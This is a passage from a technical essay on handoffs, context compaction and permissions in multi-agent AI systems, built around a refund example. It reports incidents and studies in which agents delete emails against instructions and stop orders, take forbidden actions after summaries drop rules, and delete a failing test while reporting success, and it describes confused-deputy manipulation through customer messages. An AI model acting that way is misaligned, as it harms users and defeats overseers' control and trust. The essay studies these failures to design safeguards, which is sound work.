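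These percentages are probably somewhat high. Liu chose the ten games with the largest loss for each model, and some of those losses will have been bad luck that a new run wouldn't repeat. Over all 56 games, writing from the full record still recovered most of Sol's loss, 0.39 of 0.64 marks, or about 61 percent.

Summarising a summary does so much damage because each agent can leave out details that matter only when combined with later ones. Suppose a rule becomes clear only when someone compares a lamp's behaviour in three different lives. The first agent sees the lamp blink but doesn't know that this matters, so it leaves the blink out of its note. The second agent does the same. By the third life, there has been enough evidence to work out the rule, but no agent has all of it. An agent that can read the earlier records can still make the comparison.

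Liu's grading of the notes supports this explanation. Each game's rules form a list of facts, so another model could mark each fact in a note as right, wrong or absent. When a relay note by Sol had a fact right, the next note kept it 89 percent of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 percent of the time. Wrong statements were rare, but the next writer repeated them far more often than it corrected them. The loss almost vanished in games that Sol could work out within two lives, where one writer could see nearly everything that mattered.

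This also explains why better instructions to the writer helped so little, since no wording can make a writer record a pattern it was never in a position to see. On the same ten games, Sol's relay scored 1.65 with a plain request for a note, 1.98 when asked to revise the old note, and 1.57 when asked for a ledger of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open. More space did help. Relay notes of 1,500 characters scored 3.83, presumably because they had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. A writer with the full record scored 3.47 in 300 characters and gained nothing from a longer limit.

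Liu advises storing the complete record separately and letting the writer of each new summary read it. Liu counts storage as the only drawback, but a model also has to read the record, which may not fit into any context window on a very long job. Lei and colleagues describe a way to avoid this problem. Whenever their simulation agent moves between writing, checking and repairing a step, the system discards the conversation and builds a new context from the stored plan and the current state of the model. The agent can open the older records if it needs them. The system passed 16 of 18 test runs, but that result doesn't show how much this method contributed.

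The games are artificial, and most refunds contain no hidden rule. The finding applies more directly to cases where the meaning of an event becomes clear only later. For example, a password reset on Monday, a new phone number on Wednesday and a refund request on Friday may each look harmless to the agent on duty. If each agent summarises only the previous summary, Friday's agent may never see all three together.

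### The dispute between Cognition and Anthropic

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, told developers to share complete traces between agents and, by default, to rule out any design that doesn't do this.

Yan's example is a clone of the game Flappy Bird. An orchestrator asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The first misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario, and the second makes a bird that moves wrongly. Copying the original request to both would help, but in a real product the request comes out of a long conversation and several tool calls, any of which might affect its meaning. Even with the full trace up to that point, the subagents could still choose clashing visual styles, because neither sees the other's work. Yan's principle is that actions carry implicit decisions. His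 remedy was for a single agent to do the work in sequence, with a separate model to compress the history if the job gets too long.

The next day, Anthropic published its account of a research system that does split work among agents. A lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, which search in parallel and report back. On an internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. In one task, the agents had to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

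By Anthropic's figures, a multi-agent system also uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. So part of the 90.2 percent may come from the team's use of more tokens, and Anthropic gives no comparison with a single agent using the same number.

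Anthropic's experience with briefings was fairly similar to Yan's. Early versions of its lead agent gave subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It also warned that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for tasks that require all agents to share the same context, including most coding.

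The two sides therefore disagreed mostly because they had different jobs in mind. Subagents can produce conflicting work when they write parts of the same program, but not just by reading different web pages. Yan noted in 2025 that subagents in Anthropic's Claude Code mostly answered questions and didn't write code.

The two companies' positions have since moved closer. In January 2026 Anthropic advised developers to divide work by the context it needs. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why it made each choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a team of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Lookups are better suited to delegation. In Anthropic's example, a subagent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns the 50 to 100 that the support agent needs. Someone still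 has to choose the right details to return. The example returns the order's status and purchase date, which would be useless for deciding whether a customer paid $4,800 twice.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents. But it concedes that the orchestrator becomes a bottleneck, because it has to notice when one subagent finds something another needs and pass it on, and that details often get lost after several such handoffs. Agents can avoid this by writing findings to a shared store, but then they may duplicate work or keep responding to each other's entries without making progress.

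Cognition now deploys several agents together. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that the systems that work have only one agent writing while the others advise. When the writing agent consults a stronger model, it passes on its full context, because a selection might leave out what the adviser needs. Cognition's code reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58 percent of them severe. Unlike the adviser, it works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. Yan's explanation is that a reviewer with a short, clean context reasons better and isn't inclined to accept the mistaken assumptions in the original instructions. The writing agent then uses its fuller knowledge to decide which findings to act on.

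Yan doesn't publish a comparison between reviewers with and without shared context, or say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms. But the idea is plausible, and it implies that which record to hand over depends on the receiver's job. An agent that continues the work needs to know what its predecessor tried, but a reviewer may do better without the predecessor's reasons, as long as someone who knows them reads the review.

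### When a person takes over

A person can't use the full history the way an agent can. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the median first prompt with a raw trace was 87,000 characters long, which would take someone about an hour to read. People also know things that agents don't, such as which customers call every week, and they can ask questions.

The best-known evidence on structured handoffs between people comes from hospitals. I-PASS, a format doctors use at shift changes, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the case so the outgoing doctor can correct it.

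Amy Starmer and colleagues tested a programme built around this format in nine hospitals and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014. They compared error rates among trainee doctors' patients before and after the programme began, over 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions, while unpreventable harm hardly changed. The spoken handoff took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

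Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The study had no separate control group, so other changes over the same period may account for some of the improvement. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so nobody can credit the whole effect to the five headings. A company that copies the form without the training may not get the same result.

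Most of the agent records above lack two of the headings. Contingency planning covers what to do if something goes wrong and is easy to add as a field. Synthesis by the receiver is harder to add because in a transfer the sender stops immediately. A developer could keep triage active until billing has restated the request, the open blockers and the next step, and have code compare the restatement with the record. This requires an extra model call, which seems worthwhile when $4,800 is involved but excessive for a question about opening hours.

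In customer service, an agent may transfer a case to an employee because the customer is angry, the request is unusual or a rule requires a person. OpenAI's escalation example includes a field for the reason, which a developer can pass on. The function that receives it can also start fetching data as soon as the model requests the transfer, so a company could use it to open a ticket with the customer's messages, the payments and the reason attached. We can't tell from the hospital figures how much this would help, because a doctor can question the colleague who is leaving, while an employee who takes over from triage usually has only the record and the customer. Asking the customer again is slow and annoying, and in the refund case it is also risky, because a thief who has taken over the account would answer too.

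People and agents can also work in the same place from the start. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes shared threads that let anyone pick up where someone else stopped. Nobody has to prepare a separate record, but whoever picks up the work may have a long thread to read.

The person's reply has to enter the record as well. In the system that Lei and colleagues built, the agent keeps its conversation with the engineer in one context until the exchange ends. It then writes any correction into the stored files, where it becomes part of the specification for that step. Without this, the correction would vanish the next time the system rebuilt the agent's context. (In the tests an AI reviewer stood in for the engineer, so they don't show how well real engineers cope with the arrangement.)

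### A record for the refund

Suppose the billing agent stops work on the evening of 10 March and a new session continues the next morning. The manager has approved the amount, but nobody has phoned the customer yet. The record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's words | "You charged me twice and I've moved banks, please send the $4,800 to my new account." | Copied from the message |
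| Task owner | Billing agent, which also replies to the customer | Code |
| Payments received | $4,800 on 3 March and $4,800 on 4 March, same order number | Payment database |
| Money refunded | None, and no attempt so far | Payment log |
| Bank account | Changed on 9 March | Customer database |
| Amount above $1,000 | Cleared: manager approved $4,800 on 10 March | Approval system |
| New bank account | Open: do not pay until an employee confirms the change by phone | Policy system |
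| Understanding of the problem | One order, two charges; the customer wants the second one back | Billing agent |
| Remaining uncertainty | Whether the customer made the account change | Billing agent |
| Next action | Ask an employee to call the phone number on file from before 9 March | Billing agent |
| If something goes wrong | If the customer denies the change, stop and alert the fraud team; if nobody answers, try again and leave the refund unpaid | Billing agent |
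| Full record | Links to the conversation, every tool result and the approval | Code |

The customer's words appear in full because a paraphrase such as "customer requests refund to account on file" would hide the reason for the call-back. The two conditions have separate rows so that no one mistakes the approval for permission to pay. Code fills in everything already recorded in another system, and the billing agent adds only its interpretation and plan.

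If the case is handed off again, the next writer should update the facts from the databases and reread the linked conversation instead of editing the previous wording. The employee who makes the call needs the same record, but with the open condition and the phone number at the top.

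## How rules and conditions are lost on the way

The refund record gives the rule its own row, but most handoffs put rules in the same text as everything else. Whoever shortens that text can drop a rule or soften it, and softening is harder to notice.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an agent had deleted her email. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware, she had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue twice told it to stop, in different words, and then ran to the computer to kill the processes.

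The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reported that the routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's account that the agent lost the instruction during compaction. The real inbox was reportedly large enough to trigger compaction, which would explain why the problem hadn't appeared in the tests.

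Reports of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the whole inbox was deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, and the database entry mentions only an attempt to delete.

Compaction may well explain why the deletions began, but not why Yue's two orders to stop had no effect, since Yue sent them after the deletions had started.

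### Recreating the incident

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Yue's explanation in a simulated mailbox. The paper calls an instruction like Yue's a side constraint, meaning a user's standing instruction on how a task may be done. Removing a side constraint leaves the task the same but makes more ways of doing it acceptable.

The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Its task was to review 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), suggest deletions, and delete nothing until told to. It had a working delete tool with no approval gate. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the system replaced it with a summary, using the same summarising instructions as OpenClaw. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going" but never authorised a deletion.

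The team produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times with different wording, which gives 100 sessions:

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary still included the instruction in only 25 sessions. A deletion occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions, compared with 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped the instruction. This fits Yue's account, but the sample is effectively smaller than 100 sessions because each summary accounts for five of them.

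In one of the failures, the summary had changed "suggest deletions" into the task of deleting promotional and spam emails. The otherwise harmless message "keep going" then became an instruction to delete them, and the agent deleted ten.

Restating the rule more than halved the failures, but 13 remained. In one of these sessions, the agent wrote a statement that resembled approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails. So some of the danger comes from how the model handles a rule that is in its context.

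### How often a summary keeps the rule

Wang and colleagues then measured more broadly how well summaries retain rules. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as "use metric units" or "show me the draft before you send anything", and placed each at the start of 50 long histories of chats, tasks with tools, and web research. GPT-5.4 judged whether a reader could recover the rule from the summary. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with all of them.

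| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic instructions | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic instructions | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic instructions | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw instructions | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
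| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic instructions | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw instructions | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 17 percent average retention is the unweighted mean of these 24 numbers, and it does not describe any actual system very well. GPT-5.4-mini averages 50 percent, even though it had to summarise histories of 220,000 tokens instead of 100,000. The mean without that model is 6 percent.

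The chat column also reports an unusually hard test. Each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations, with the rule at the start, so a human note-taker might leave the rule out too.

Still, the losses aren't surprising given what the summariser has to do. At 100,000 tokens, the summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the history. Under the Anthropic instructions, the summariser is meant to include whatever helps the agent carry on, such as the current state and next steps, but a rule about what not to do doesn't fit either example. The OpenClaw instructions include a heading for constraints and preferences, which probably explains their better results outside the chats.

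Several other things affected retention:

- **Length.** On the tool-use histories, retention was around 90 percent at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the history grew. The summaries stayed about the same length.
- **Position.** With gpt-oss-120b and the OpenClaw instructions, the summary kept 36 percent of rules from the start of the tool-use history, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the end.
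- **Wording.** With the Anthropic instructions, the same model kept 9 percent of plainly worded rules. Calling the rule an important constraint raised this to 22 percent, and adding "for the rest of this session" as well raised it to 24 percent.
- **Repetition.** Stating a rule up to ten times in different places helped a good deal, and going beyond thirty added almost nothing.

A user's first message is therefore a poor place for a lasting rule, although it is where most people would put one.

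### From retention to behaviour

A rule that disappears from a summary does no harm if the agent would have followed it anyway. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues asked a model to choose between an answer that obeyed the rule and one that broke it, and calculated "effective retention":

ER = (c − b) / (u − b)

Here c is the rate of obedient answers after compaction, b is the baseline rate with the full history but no rule, and u is the rate when the rule comes directly after the summary. A score of 1 means compaction did not reduce obedience, and 0 means answers were obedient only as often as they were without the rule.

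For gpt-oss-120b with the Anthropic instructions, on the tool-use histories, c was 58.5 percent, b was 46.1 and u was 98.3:

ER = (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 ≈ 0.24

Most of the 58.5 percent obedience rate is the baseline, so the rule kept only about a quarter of its possible effect.

Compaction doesn't account for all of the rest, however. When the model had the full history with the rule still in it, it followed the rule in 65.1 percent of cases, or only 0.36 on the same scale. Qwen3-30B did better after compaction (59.8 percent) than with the full history and the rule (45.7 percent). A rule 100,000 tokens back has a weak effect even when it is still in the context, and a short summary that keeps it can work better.

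The team also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, and the records of agents that worked on those issues. No compaction method kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints. Yet after compaction, models still chose the answer that followed the constraint 80 to 86 percent of the time, even with LLMLingua-2, which had kept under 1 percent. Many of the constraints were probably things a sensible programmer would do anyway, or had already shaped the work. Retention figures alone therefore overstate how often models break constraints after compaction.

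### Company rules and common-sense rules

Rules that nobody could guess are at the greatest risk of being lost. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran 1,323 sessions with seven models. In the main test, an agent received a policy, did a long stretch of routine work, and then got a request that the policy forbade, such as a purchase above a $100 limit. A program checked the agent's tool call, so the scoring didn't depend on a model's judgement.

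No model broke the policy while it was in view, but after one compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of sessions. The rate varied by model, from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 and 4 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5.

Violations of company-specific policies rose most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms. No model disclosed a customer's social security number or switched off audit logging after compaction, presumably because its training already discourages both. The refund rules are company-specific, and nothing in a model's training suggests that the threshold for manager approval is $1,000.

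Chen also tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when Chen removed it from the summary by hand, and in none when Chen put it back. In another test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. There were only 15 runs of each kind, but the difference is large. A developer who uses a cheaper model to write the summaries may make an otherwise safe agent unsafe.

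Violations rose with repeated compaction, from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds. An agent on a job lasting several days could easily go through more than four. Agents lose learned facts in a similar way when they write each note from the previous one.

Restoring the rule worked every time in Chen's study, but Wang and colleagues still saw deletions in 13 of 100 sessions after restating theirs. This is probably because Chen's agents had to make one decision, while the mailbox agent could go wrong at every email.

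### A requirement turns into a remark

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* examines cases where the rule is neither fully kept in the record nor entirely missing from it. In its setup, one model call finds the blocker, a second writes the handoff note, and a third acts on that note.

The paper divides a blocker into four parts, which for the call-back would be:

| Part | Question it answers | In the refund |
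|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Does this forbid the action? | Do not pay |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first? | Someone confirms the new account by phone |
| Owner | Who can resolve it? | An employee authorised to make the call |
| Fallback | What may the agent do meanwhile? | Request the call and leave the refund unpaid |

A note "deactivates" the blocker if it no longer makes the forbidden action depend on resolving the condition. This includes notes that omit parts of the blocker and notes that keep the topic only as a caveat.

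The experimenters had the second model rewrite the blocker in five ways. The refund wordings below are illustrations, and each pair of rates comes from the more damaging version of that rewrite:

| Rewrite | What it might look like in the refund | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | "Customer wants $4,800 back, manager approved" | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitting it into a plan | "Pay by Friday, confirming details along the way" | 65.3% | 29.2% |
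| Convergence | "Triage and billing both see this as low risk" | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Deferring ownership | "Whoever pays should be comfortable with the account" | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Substituting a precedent | "We paid this customer to a new account last year" | 38.3% | 24.2% |

When the note simply repeated the blocker in full, the third model never chose the forbidden action.

Compressing notes over several steps damaged nearly all of them, but deferring ownership led to almost twice as many forbidden actions as compression did. This is probably because deferring ownership leaves the decision to an agent that has no right to make it, while compression only makes the note incomplete. When compression kept the fixed fields, it still damaged 27.8 percent of notes, but none of these runs ended in a forbidden action.

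These percentages measure how much harm each kind of rewriting does, but not how often agents write such notes unprompted, because the experimenters chose the rewrite. The tasks were also invented, with a short list of possible actions. Results varied greatly by model. Across all conditions, including the harmless ones, GPT-5.4 deactivated 2.9 percent of blockers without extended reasoning and 17.6 percent with it (68 runs each), and DeepSeek V4 Pro deactivated 65 to 70 percent.

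The scoring relied partly on the note-writing models' own statements. As a check, five other models judged 240 notes without knowing which condition they came from. They agreed with the original scoring on 93 percent of notes overall, but on only 65 percent when asked whether the note preserved the owner. Findings about lost ownership are therefore less certain than the rest.

### Repairing the note

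The researchers next took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and tried to repair them. Without repair, the third model chose the forbidden action in 85.2 percent of runs and recognised the blocker in 6.2 percent. After they inserted all four parts, forbidden actions fell to zero and recognition rose to 99.2 percent.

They also left out one part at a time. In a separate experiment with newly written notes, where the rate without repair was 81.2 percent, they added only one part. The table gives the rate of forbidden actions:

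| Part | Only this part added | Only this part left out |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | 0% | 7.0% |
| Prerequisite | 73.4% | 0% |
| Owner | 21.9% | 0% |
| Fallback | 10.9% | 0% |

The stop label helped by far the most, because it connects the missing call-back to the payment. The prerequisite alone hardly helped, because it records that nobody has made the call-back without connecting that fact to the payment.

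But the experiment's setup favours the label. The third model had instructions to stop for an explicit blocker but not for a caveat. A model with other instructions might stop as soon as it saw that the call-back was missing. The repair that added a fallback also replaced the note's recommended action, which helps explain why it did so well.

The label alone isn't enough for a working handoff either. It prevented every forbidden action, but 73.4 percent of those notes failed the test for preserving the blocker. An agent that reads only "do not pay" won't pay, but it may not know which call would release the refund or who can make it, so the customer could wait a long time.

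### Warning the reader instead

Another way to prevent the forbidden payment is to change the instructions of the agent that reads the note instead of the note itself. When the third model received the same 64 notes with an instruction to check for visible authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent. A stricter instruction reduced them to zero.

The notes themselves were as bad as before, with 95.3 percent of the blockers deactivated. The instruction works because it makes the reader look for an approval whether or not the note lists one as required, so it doesn't help other readers who haven't been given it.

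Suppose the billing agent has this instruction and the payout agent doesn't. Billing reads in the note that whoever pays should be comfortable with the account, looks for confirmation, finds none and declines to pay. A test of billing's action alone would pass. But if billing then forwards the note unchanged, payout may send the money. This is an inference, because the study didn't include a second reader, but the damaged wording is still in the note and any later agent could act on it.

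A company benefits from having both, because the check protects the payment when a note is bad and the repaired note saves later agents from rediscovering the condition.

### Constraint drift

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) places these losses in a wider category, "constraint drift". Under its definition, a rule has force when it is available at the moment of action, it is attached to the authority under which the agent acts, someone can check it against the action's effects, and someone can later reconstruct why the action was allowed. Drift occurs when any of these conditions weakens during a job.

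They distinguish five modes, using a coding agent as the example:

| Mode | Where it arises | Coding example | Refund equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | Summaries and stored notes | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" | The call-back drops out of the summary |
| Authority drift | Delegation | An agent with read-only access ends up editing live settings | An agent asked to look up a payment makes one |
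| Information-flow drift | Messages and tool calls | A secret key enters an internal message | Bank details go to a subagent that needs only the order number |
| Accountability drift | Logs | Nobody can show that a file deletion was authorised | The log has the amount but not who confirmed the account |
| Utility-induced drift | Pressure to succeed | The agent deletes a failing test and reports success | The agent skips the call-back to close the case |

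The modes overlap, as the paper acknowledges. The deleted inbox began as memory drift, and a note that defers ownership involves both memory and authority. The list is most useful for showing that a perfect summary would fix only the failure mode in the first row.

The paper argues for a position, and its one empirical test covers only information flow and logging. Li and colleagues searched 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems for private data. They found it in the final answer in 27.2 percent of runs and in messages between agents in 68.8 percent. Filtering the final answer cut the first figure to 2.9 percent but did not change the second. When they also checked every message and memory write, leaks through these internal channels fell to 4.6 percent.

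This is good evidence that the final answer is the wrong place to look for a broken rule. It is weaker evidence for drift, because it shows where data leaked but not that an agent had followed the rule before losing it. The team also applied the filter to old recordings, so the agents never had to work with the censored messages.

The proposed remedy is to store each important rule as a signed record outside the conversation and have software check every critical action against it. A vague rule such as "be careful with this data" can't be turned into such a check, but Li and colleagues argue that only rules that decide whether a critical action may go ahead need an exact form, and that vaguer ones can be left to human reviewers. That seems right for the refund, where both conditions are easy to state exactly.

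### How existing tools compact a conversation

A harness, the program that runs an agent's loop and manages its context, determines what is kept during compaction. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, keeps the whole history, so it loses no rules, but this works only while the job fits in the context window.

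Most long-running agents need something else, and the common choices differ in what they keep word for word. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, compared three methods for Pi, the coding agent from which OpenClaw takes its summarising instructions:

- Pi's default has a model write a summary under fixed headings. Nothing in it is guaranteed to be the user's own wording.
- An extension called pi-vcc uses no model. It keeps a shortened first request and the most recent stretch of work, with a tool for looking up the rest.
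- Their own extension, transparent-compact-pi, keeps every user message and everything the agent wrote to the user, in order. It removes the agent's private reasoning and the results of tool calls, tells the agent so, and provides a tool for recovering them.

The test used one real coding session, restarted many times from the moment before its first compaction. At that point, the agent had just decided how to solve the problem. It kept to that decision in 24 of 35 runs with transparent-compact-pi, 13 of 35 with Pi's summary and 12 of 35 with pi-vcc. Without compaction, it kept to it in all 15 runs.

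In the experiment, 26 of Pi's 35 summaries stated flatly that the chosen solution was impossible, although the agent had already worked out that it was possible. Some agents then treated this as their own finding. A summary can change a question from settled to open, or the reverse, and the agent has little reason to doubt it. This applies to rules as well, although the experiment concerned a plan rather than a prohibition, and the researchers were testing their own product on a single case. Woolford and Suzuki also cite work in which summaries contained approvals that nobody had given, and agents acted on them.

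Claude Code partly guards against this. After compaction, it tells the agent that the latest messages are verbatim, that the summary may be out of date, and where to find the full transcript. This helps an agent that suspects a gap, but an agent that has lost a rule usually doesn't suspect one.

Other widely used components offer less protection. In Chen's tests with DeepSeek V4 Flash, agents broke the policy in 19 of 20 runs with the summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents. They broke it in all 20 runs with a buffer from Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages, because the buffer always discarded the policy.

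### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the summariser to preserve the user's rules. Wang and colleagues added this request to the Anthropic instructions and tested it on the chats, the hardest of their three settings. Retention rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B, so both models still lost more than 60 percent of the rules.

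Moving the rules out of the summariser's reach works much better. Wang and colleagues built a separate extractor, which runs on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model:

1. After each user message, the extractor looks for an instruction that is meant to last. It also sees the agent's previous message, so that it can interpret phrases such as "do that from now on".
2. If it finds one, it writes the rule as a single sentence and adds it to a list, unless the list already has it.
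3. When the system compacts the history, it attaches the list to the end of the summary.

The list contained 90.3 percent of the rules in the chats, 93.7 percent in the tool-use histories and 95.1 percent in the research. Obedience rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. The extractor does well because its task is easier than the summariser's. It answers one question about one message at a time, whereas the summariser has to choose what matters from 100,000 tokens. Even the longest chats took only 13 seconds in total. A developer would also need a way to remove a rule from the list when the user withdraws it.

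Chen's version, "constraint pinning", stores the exact text of a policy and puts it back after every compaction. This eliminated violations for all seven models and used about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the agents overly cautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions with the pinned policy, compared with 90 percent when the policy was somewhere in the full history.

| Remedy | Result | What it can miss |
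|---|---|---|
| Ask the summariser to keep rules | 25 to 38% retained in long chats | Most rules |
| Keep the oldest and newest messages | No violations in Chen's test | A rule given in the middle |
| Keep every user message | Better continuity in one coding session | Rules from documents or tools |
| Put the rule in the system message, which some harnesses never compact | No violations in Chen's test | Rules that arrive during the job |
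| Extract users' rules into a list | 90 to 95% retained | Rules that don't come from the user |
| Pin the exact policy text | No violations in Chen's test | Rules that nobody wrote down |

The results come from different tasks, so the table doesn't rank the remedies. The studies of lost rules used mostly small or open-weight models, and none tested a model newer than GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may write better summaries, but GPT-6.1 Terra didn't keep to the earlier plan in any of 20 runs when Woolford and Suzuki gave it Pi's default compaction.

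The refund's call-back rule is company policy, and the customer never mentions it. An extractor that reads only the customer's messages would miss it, and might instead save "please don't phone me, I'm travelling" as a standing instruction. The company should therefore load its own rules from the policy system after every compaction and at every handoff, and store the customer's wishes in a separate list that can't override them. Since some agents delete emails even when the instruction is in their context, the payment software should also check that the call-back was made.

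## Carrying identity and permission along the chain

The payment software can't check for a call-back until it can identify whose case this is. The billing agent's call contains an order number, an amount and an account number. It doesn't show who the agent is acting for, what that person allowed, or that the request came through triage. The conversation may contain all of this, but the payment software doesn't read conversations, and it shouldn't rely on them, because anyone who writes to the company can put text there. Identity and permission therefore have to be passed separately from the conversation, in a form that ordinary software can verify.

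### One account for every agent

The quickest way to connect agents to a company's systems is through a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. The developer creates one, gives it every right that any of the agents needs, and lets all the agents log in with the same key.

Triage needs to read orders and billing needs to pay refunds, so the shared account can do both. Triage has no payment tool, but it can still pay refunds if it has a general tool, such as one that runs code with the account's key. The payment log shows the same name for every refund, whichever agent paid it. If triage misbehaves and the company disables the account, billing stops too.

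Separate accounts solve these problems but leave a worse one. Suppose a thief writes in and quotes the number of somebody else's $4,800 order. The thief has no right to that refund, but the billing agent is allowed to pay any refund. If the thief's message leads the agent to request the refund, the payment software will approve it because the agent is allowed to make that request.

Security engineers call the billing agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that a requester induces to use rights the requester lacks. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler could write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no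 right to change that file, but nothing limited the compiler to the user's rights when it saved the debugging output.

A language model is probably easier to confuse than a compiler, because its instructions and the material it works on are the same kind of text. Better instructions may help, but it is more dependable to have the payment software check the customer's permissions as well as the agent's.

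### Exchanging tokens

OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for letting a program act for someone without that person's password. The person logs in at an authorization server, and the program receives an access token, which is often signed data that specifies the person, the permitted operations and an expiry time. RFC 8693, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, adds a way to exchange one token for another when a different program takes over.

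The new token can follow either of two patterns. Under impersonation, it names only the customer, so the payment software can't tell the billing agent from the customer. Under delegation, it names the customer as the subject and the agent as the actor. (OAuth's "delegation" covers any program acting for someone else, including an agent that has received a transfer.)

For the refund, the exchange would run like this:

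1. The customer logs in, and the authorization server issues a token to the chat application.
2. The program that runs triage sends the server this token as the "subject token" and triage's own credential as the "actor token". It asks for the right to read orders.
3. The server verifies both, applies the company's rules about what triage may do, and returns a token with the customer as subject and triage as actor.
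4. After the transfer, the program that runs billing sends triage's token and billing's credential, and asks for a token that the payment software will accept.
5. The server makes billing the current actor and moves triage one level down in the record.
6. The program attaches this token to the payment call. The payment software checks the signature, the expiry time and the permitted operation, and then checks that the order belongs to the customer in the token.

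The two agents' tokens would contain these claims, as OAuth calls the fields:

| Claim | Meaning | Triage's token | Billing's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Server that issued it | `shop-login` | `shop-login` |
| `sub` | Person it concerns | `customer-7731` | `customer-7731` |
| `aud` | System that may accept it | `order-database` | `payment-software` |
| `scope` | Permitted operations | `orders:read` | `refunds:create` |
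| `exp` | Expiry | 10 March, 16:17 | 10 March, 16:11 |
| `jti` | Identifier of the token | `t-301` | `t-318` |
| `act` | Who is acting | `{"sub": "triage-agent"}` | `{"sub": "billing-agent", "act": {"sub": "triage-agent"}}` |

(Real tokens give the time as a number of seconds.) With these claims, the thief's request fails at step 6 because the thief logged in as a different customer. The request would still succeed if the thief had taken over the right customer's login, so the company also needs the call-back.

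The scope `refunds:create` is rather broad. A later OAuth standard, RFC 9396, lets a token include structured details, so the server could limit billing's token to this order and to $4,800.

The code that runs the models' tool calls can hold these tokens, so the tokens never need to appear in the models' context. Most access tokens work for anyone who has a copy, so if a developer puts one in the handoff record, every later reader of the record gets that token's permissions.

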